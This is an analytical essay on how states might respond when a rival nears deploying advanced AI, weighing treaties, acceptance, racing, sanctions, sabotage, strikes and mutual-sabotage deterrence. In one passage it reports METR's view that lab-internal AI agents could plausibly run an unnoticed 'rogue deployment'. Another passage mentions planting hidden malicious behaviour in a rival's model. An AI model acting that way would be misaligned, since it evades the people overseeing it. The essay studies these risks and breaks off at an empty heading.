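# Agreements between states before advanced AI is deployed: what they would contain and whether they are the least-bad option

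## When a rival state is close to deploying advanced AI

The rival AI deployment problem is the question of what a state should do when it has strong evidence that another state will soon be able to deploy advanced AI, and fears the consequences. "Advanced AI" here means AI powerful enough that one state's use of it could threaten the security, economy or values of others. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, named the problem in *The Rival AI Deployment Problem* (2022), an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his scenario, the state has convincing evidence of a greater than 75% chance that its rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years.

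A state whose rival is close to deploying advanced AI can acquiesce, which means accepting the deployment without seriously trying to stop or shape it. It can seek a pre-deployment agreement, in which states settle in advance when and how advanced AI may be deployed. Or it can take coercive action, which means threatening or using sanctions, sabotage or military strikes to delay or end the rival's programme.

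Belfield thought an agreement might be the least bad of these. Whether he was right depends partly on how closely the real situation resembles his scenario, which he acknowledged was simplified. He assumed that one system arrives suddenly, that states control its development, that other states feel threatened by it, and that those states know how far their rival has got. Some of these assumptions fit late 2026 much better than others.

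### What counts as deployment

Belfield used "deployment" to mean any use of an AI system that affects the world materially, economically or politically, which is broader than the usual software sense of releasing a product to customers. A developer deploys a system by letting it out of a closed-off test environment, but also if it keeps it contained and acts on its recommendations, so use inside the developer's own organisation counts. Belfield also included starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI, even though the system doesn't exist yet.

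He did not argue at length for counting training, but there is a good reason to count it. Once the training run ends, the developer can use the system inside its own data centres, and a rival may not notice. A state that wants terms therefore has to secure them before the run begins.

Internal use can also be dangerous in itself. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" and plausibly had a motive to do so. In a rogue deployment, a group of agents keeps working on its own without any person knowing.

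The broad definition requires someone to forecast what a training run will produce before it starts. Nobody can do this with certainty, so a treaty would need a measurable proxy for "likely to produce advanced AI".

A pre-deployment agreement would bind states to one another and apply from the decision to train a model. AI policy already uses "pre-deployment" in another sense, to describe testing products before their wide release. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes a first wave of policy that concentrates on such testing, including the EU's AI Act and the strategy of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Testers run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and "red teaming", in which they deliberately try to make it misbehave. When a government tests a company's model, the arrangement binds one government and one company and concerns a model that already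 exists. The company may have been using that model internally for months, in which case deployment in Belfield's sense has already happened.

### Compute, loss and safety cases

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It appeals to regulators because it depends on chips and electricity, which outsiders can at least try to count. But it is a looser guide to what a model can do than many people supposed. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each, in many cases far fewer. He added that people usually overestimate the figure, in remarks carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

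Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, in the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability *p_i*, the loss over *N* tokens is the average −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p_i*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss. In this example the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

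Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, good enough to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

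A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic made an argument of this kind in its February 2026 risk report, concluding that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a useful precedent for a treaty based on safety cases, because it took a reviewer with unusual access to show that the argument was inadequate.

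### Whether advanced AI arrives all at once

Belfield assumed that a single system would arrive suddenly because this made the tensions between states easier to see, though he found gradual progress more plausible. Progress has been gradual so far. Developers release improved models in quick succession and keep stronger ones in house. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, and that the newest was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

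METR's best-known measure of this progress is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

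METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the measure is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours, or do whatever a person does in that time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third and always failed at another third. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for these tasks to measure well, and METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

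In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models, using more open-ended and far longer tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled every four months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had found a similar split. The measures on which it detected acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can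 check the answer.

The most direct evidence on sudden arrival is about AI's role in building AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Progress on AECI, an index of benchmark scores, accelerated 1.9-fold. EconoTimes, in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), noted that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

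A doubling of the pace of progress is much less sudden than an overnight leap, but if analysts estimate Belfield's two-year window from the old pace, they have about one year of warning.

Evidence from daily work inside the companies suggests more modest abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company figures with forecasts that extend the trend in METR's benchmark. The forecast length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's stronger point is that the gap widened between June and October, since a benchmark that always overstated ability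 by the same factor would still give the right growth rate.

Faster AI research could still lead to a sudden jump in capabilities through a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Davidson concluded from the METR findings that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. He became only moderately more inclined to expect this acceleration to follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much the extra labour adds to the total research effort.

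Sudden progress is therefore a real possibility in the next few years, although progress over the last few has been more gradual. Gradual progress gives states more time to talk, but no obvious moment to start.

### Whether states are in charge

Belfield assumed that states would control advanced AI, partly because he thought this likely for such an important technology. In 2026, however, companies build the frontier models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents already doing well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while OpenAI employees "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

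Belfield addressed this objection in a 2022 reply to a commenter. He granted that governments were not major players in cutting-edge AI research, but offered cyberattacks as a parallel. Private contractors and criminals develop many of the tools, yet governments directed the biggest operations, such as Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges. AI might go the same way. The parallel shows that states can take charge of a privately built technology when the stakes are high enough, but it is little evidence that they would do so early enough to negotiate. Until they do, a government that signs an agreement is promising to control firms whose most advanced work it may not fully understand. The assumption that states are in charge of AI is therefore better treated as a condition each party would have to meet at home than as a fact about 2026.

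### Whether states are worried and well informed

Belfield wrote that almost no policymakers in 2022 were much concerned about advanced AI, and that this was reasonable given the uncertainty. Security specialists, at least, have become more concerned since then. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. The contributors debate whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in a more rapid phase of change.

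Researchers disagree about how governments would react. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that states have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival racing to build advanced AI. The reply in AI Frontiers is that intelligence services need little reason to spy on foreign AI projects. That is surely right, but a government can spy on a rival's laboratories and still have no policy towards them. The assumption that states feel threatened is plausible for the strongest powers, but it has not yet been tested in a crisis.

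The assumption that states know how far their rivals have got is the weakest of the four. Belfield himself listed the precedents against it. The first Soviet atomic bomb surprised the United States in the 1940s, and Western intelligence missed the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s. American officials also overestimated the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when they believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. An AI project is easier to hide than a missile field because it can share data centres with ordinary computing.

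Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges in its introduction that "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." In it, the company proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Such disclosures help, as do the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November and December 2026, but they are voluntary, and each company chooses what to leave out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

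Including a company's internal models can change the conclusion about how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has kept its old pace apart from one step up in 2026, but that this argument fails once internal models are included. Even METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. METR was evaluating an American company, Anthropic, at its invitation and with its data, and could still only estimate that the current pace was between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. A foreign government would have to reach 75% confidence about a rival's next two years through espionage and inference.

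## The case for accepting a rival's deployment or getting there first

A state whose rival is close to deploying advanced AI can let the deployment go ahead or try to deploy first. Neither option requires the rival's consent or a threat against it. The choice depends largely on how much the state would lose if its rival won and how carefully the rival would build its system.

### Accepting the deployment

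Accepting a rival's deployment avoids war. The United States and China, the leading countries in AI development, both have nuclear weapons, so trying to stop either by force could do more damage than the deployment itself. A state that accepts the deployment can still try to persuade its rival to be careful. Most countries will probably end up accepting anyway, because they can neither overtake nor coerce a great power.

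Great powers rarely let a challenger overtake them peacefully. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 12 wars among 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one. But the Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution between 1989 and 1991 without a major external or civil war, and Britain gave way to the United States as the leading world power in the mid-twentieth century. The United States had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and later had a similar head start with the thermonuclear bomb, but it did not strike the Soviet programme in either period.

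No government in these cases knowingly let a hostile rival acquire something that would leave it defenceless, so none of them closely resembles the AI problem. The Soviet Union broke up largely from within, and Britain yielded to an ally with a similar political system. The United States let a rival catch up but kept its own bombs, so it could still deter an attack. American research on missile defence is a nearer parallel, since a working shield could have removed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union didn't go to war over it, but this may be because the shield never worked, even after 40 years and some $40 billion.

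The case for acceptance is therefore much stronger if advanced AI would not have that effect. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews these arguments and adds that AI-driven growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources. If Fearon is right, a state could accept its rival's deployment, still defend itself and share in some of the benefits.

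A state that accepted a rival's deployment would still have no say in the rival's safety precautions, and a system that escaped its developer's control could harm every country, including those that had stood aside. The state would also have no say in whose values the system served, and that choice could be permanent.

### Racing to deploy first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He also thought a race could make AI safer if the United States was well ahead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the country could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead by doing extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Washington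 could then use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime on American terms.

Others reasoned similarly that year. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to secure "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". (In 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down.) The paper also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

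The US government has since begun to describe AI as a race. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, as the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* records. That July, *America's AI Action Plan* set out a "roadmap to win the race". In June 2026 the aim was still global dominance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

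Trump came closest to Aschenbrenner's argument on 13 September 2026, when he said that winning would help address the risks of AI and that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics. Aschenbrenner had wanted whoever led the race to slow down at the critical moment, and Trump did not commit to this. Later that month, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

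The order unveiled that day makes American policy sound more radical than it is. It replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says America is in a race for SI and intends to win it. But the site uses "SI" for AI in general, including AI lessons in schools. It also promises that whoever has the largest SI ecosystem will set global standards, as the government's earlier *AI Action Plan* page did about AI. This is a policy of broad technological and commercial leadership, which a country could pursue without racing to build AI that outperforms humans at everything.

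However, the security side of the policy may be growing. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### How a race affects safety

A simple mathematical model helps to show when a lead would make AI safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

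Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in races the team would have won anyway. It wins one race in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. Extra competitors increase the danger because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

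If everyone knows everyone's capability, the key quantity is the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level at least *Δ* below the leader's level *s*. That gives it an expected value of *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its own safety level to *Δ*/*e* before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up. So a lead allows more caution, as Aschenbrenner claimed, and this effect is larger when enmity *e* is low.

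In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the larger risks. Setting *µ* to 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
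| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes a race more dangerous. But the large increase in danger comes when teams learn about their own progress, and leading AI companies already know a good deal about theirs. In their examples, learning about rivals as well adds little danger, and it can even make the race safer when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill.

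The number of teams has a bigger effect, and several American companies are competing at the frontier. A single national project could reduce the danger by merging them, which is a point in favour of Aschenbrenner's strategy. In the model, if one of two teams withdraws and the other knows it, the remaining team has no reason to skimp on safety, which is an unexpected argument for acceptance. In practice, a state that withdrew would benefit less, because its rival's companies might keep racing one another. The model also assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, which nobody has shown.

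Enmity cannot exceed 1 in this model, so a rival's victory can be as bad as a disaster but never worse. A government that fears human extinction more than defeat might behave differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model of two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the states are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If both consider catastrophe terrible enough, both pause. In between, each may prefer a joint pause but race because it doesn't trust the other.

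When the gap is wide, the leader may instead pause while the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only chance of catching up. The leader is then following Aschenbrenner's recommendation, but the world still faces the risk that a less careful rival overtakes the leader. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% figure, a rough estimate, on surveys of AI researchers, so the order of these outcomes is more informative than the exact thresholds between them.

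### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman object that the beliefs used to justify a race also make it self-defeating. They argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and act rationally to survive. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up by developing and adopting AI themselves. But a rapid jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker models might fail on much stronger ones. If control did fail, the developer would face a system that could defeat any army, including the developer's own.

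A rival that understood the stakes might also attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid an attack. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The leader might hide its progress, but a project that needs huge data centres is hard to hide, and spies might steal the results and wipe out the lead. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time for caution.

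Even a safe victory could defeat the purpose of the race. Aschenbrenner trusted American checks and balances to restrain whoever controlled the technology. Katzke and Futerman reply that an AI system able to overpower foreign armies would give its controllers similar power at home and make a coup far easier. A project built quickly and in secret would give the public little chance to impose limits. This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on the winning state being trustworthy, because the race could change who governs it.

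They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do so. But this result depends on racing alone being a poor outcome. A government confident of winning safely would score racing alone above 10 and would race whatever its rival did, which would turn the situation into a prisoner's dilemma.

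Katzke and Futerman illustrate why this confidence matters. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, racing is the rational choice. Their case against racing therefore depends on the risks of war, lost control and domestic tyranny outweighing the risk that the rival will go ahead anyway.

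The risk of war is the least certain of these. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. So a state might build a large lead in peace, then come under threat just when it wanted to use that lead.

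### How much caution a lead could buy

The reply to the Manhattan Trap is that a large enough lead would leave time for caution even in a race. American developers have a lead, which Western experts generally put at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, New York Times, 2026). Whether that is enough depends on how long the precautions would take. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at its maximum, a leader can take every precaution and stay ahead if its lead at least matches the time it would gain by dropping them all. The American lead would just cover precautions that took six months. If they took a year, it would cover half of them, and the risk of disaster in the model would be 50%.

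Nobody knows how much delay safety work requires. Developers could help to find out by recording how long they delay each model to fix safety problems and whether the fixes still work on the next, stronger model. If the delays grow with each generation, a lead of fixed length will leave time for a smaller share of the safety work. Evidence of theft also matters, because a developer has no lead over a rival that can copy its model.

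A lead is also useful only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. The best evidence of that willingness would be a public commitment to slow down under stated conditions, followed by a delay while a rival was gaining ground. Current US policy aims to lead but so far includes no such commitment. Rendall and colleagues go further and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

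The case for racing is weaker still if the rival isn't trying to win. Volz and Metz describe the United States and China as being in a race that each considers decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public conduct doesn't suggest a dash for superintelligence. Washington has even loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, which they note would be odd during a race. However, Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of a state's intentions. A secret government programme, or a sudden concentration of China's scarce chips in one project, would be much stronger evidence. Without such signs, an American sprint risks persuading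 China to start its own.

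## The case for sanctions, sabotage and strikes

A state that can't overtake its rival, and won't accept its rival deploying advanced AI, can try to hold the rival back. Coercion has an advantage over a treaty because one state can do it alone. It can ban exports or launch a cyberattack without needing the rival to sign anything or keep its word. The threat of coercion may even be enough, because a government has less reason to make a reckless attempt at superintelligence if it expects foreign saboteurs to wreck the attempt.

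### Sanctions

Financial sanctions cut a target off from loans and payments. A government could aim them at particular chipmakers and cloud companies, or at a whole economy. The United States is best placed to do this because it issues the dollar, the world's main reserve currency, and because it and its allies can shut banks out of SWIFT, the messaging network behind many international payments. China could not easily do the same to the United States, although its large foreign exchange reserves would help it withstand sanctions.

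The most important goods that trade sanctions can restrict in AI are advanced chips. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. According to *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, this policy shift "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. In May 2026, however, the Trump administration let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to ten leading Chinese technology firms, as AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026) reported. China has also put pressure on the United States by withholding critical minerals and magnets, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

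"Digital sanctions" would block a country's access to computing power or data. Three American companies have at least 60% of the world's cloud market, and the US government could order them to turn away particular customers. In an extreme case a state could cut undersea cables, though satellite internet has made this less effective. A small country that rents its computing power might have to abandon its AI programme. The United States and China have their own large data centres, so digital sanctions would only slow them down.

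Sanctions in general can likewise delay a determined great power, which will look for other suppliers or learn to make what it can't buy. They also hurt the country that imposes them. McFaul (2026) warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

### Espionage and sabotage

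More states could use clandestine operations, because these require skilled spies and hackers but no control over the world's currency or chip supply. A state could steal a rival's model, damage its project, or use leaks and disinformation to try to turn the rival's public against the project. Theft helps the thief keep up without destroying anything, but it leaves two governments with a system that perhaps neither can control.

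Saboteurs could attack a data centre's servers or power supply, or tamper with the data that a developer uses for training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme as precedents, although North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

There are technical reasons to expect that sabotage would only delay AI as well. Developers watch a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence. He also took part in tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments in a crisis. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each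 other in secret, which slowed both down but didn't stop either. He had never seen sabotage halt AI development in these games, although he acknowledges that his sample is small.

Sabotage might be better at stopping a state from using an AI system than from building one. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model, or simply claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to rely on the model in a war.

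But a secret attack can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems. It would overestimate its strength, and the enemy could not correct the mistake without revealing the operation.

### Strikes

When Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, it had one main target, in a country too weak to retaliate effectively. A strike on an AI programme might be feasible under similar conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground.

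Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even after such a strike, the developer could rebuild or move its training to data centres that survived. Delaney's list of options includes a nuclear explosion high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but this would be a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country.

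Nobody knows how a government would respond to something less drastic. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if their systems supported a war effort. A government might treat a strike on a private data centre as an attack on its economy and armed forces, even if the attacker considered the strike limited.

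### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents the most developed case for coercion, in which these dangers become a source of stability. It argues that great powers will sabotage any foreign AI project that threatens their survival, and calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation.

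If the United States raced to build superintelligence and kept control of it, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China would therefore have a reason to disrupt the project whichever outcome it expected. The United States can foresee this, so it has less to gain from starting. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed, so both would slow down.

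A state that felt threatened would begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally wider hostilities. The gentler steps give the rival a chance to back down. Unlike nuclear retaliation, MAIM is meant to stop the dangerous act before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja add that it can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project, because the deterrent is the risk of losing the project.

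For this to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is building, be able to damage it, and know which activities would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They also want states to keep their projects vulnerable. According to Delaney, this could mean that developers build data centres far from cities and military bases, and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity so that rivals can see their work. That is a lot to ask of a government, since weak security also exposes its models to criminals and terrorists.

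### Whether the threat would deter

Critics have focused on the red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research can become more automated a little at a time, with no single step that justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". METR had difficulty measuring the pace of progress at Anthropic even with the company's help, which supports this criticism.

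Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a blackout happens on a definite date. A government watching a rival automate its research would have to choose when to act, and could always find a reason to wait.

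Abecassis worries that a recursion could also go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think producing superintelligence would take months or years, which would leave time to intervene. If they are wrong, they say, states could agree on earlier red lines. Abecassis would prefer to start with earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these activities more easily, though the limits would delay some of AI's benefits.

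Threatening sabotage is harder when states cannot see how far their rivals have progressed. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this argument circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when sabotage would be justified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that deterrence through sabotage (MAIM) at least gives states a motive to solve it.

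Another objection is that failure may not be bad enough to deter anyone. According to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state that abandons its programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a state values reaching superintelligence first at *V*, the attempt costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *q*. The attempt is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *C*, compared with zero for staying out, so the threat deters the state only if *q* is greater than 1 − *C*/*V*. If *V* is 100 times *C*, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time.

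Threatening wider damage lowers the success rate that sabotage needs to deter. If successful sabotage also brings punishment worth *D*, the threat deters when *q* is greater than (*V* − *C*)/(*V* + *D*). If the punishment is as bad as victory is good, a success rate of about 50% is enough. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from disabling AI projects towards attacks on other targets, which would be much more likely to start a war. Fear of losing control of the system would lower *V* and make deterrence easier, but the governments most tempted to race probably fear this least.

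Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to prevent every attempt. Even a determined state would have to spend money on protecting its project, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions, though by then their only remaining options would be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing, but warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missiles.

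Mazarr objects that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to stand ready to do so. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each to protect its own in case the other breaks the promise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on keeping data centres vulnerable to attack.

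The better advice depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to arrive in thousands of small, uneven steps, in which case neither country needs to attack. If one country could pull decisively ahead within months, protecting its data centres would make its rival more desperate.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are right, a dangerous confrontation is about two-thirds as likely as successful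 deterrence.

### What coercion achieved in Iran

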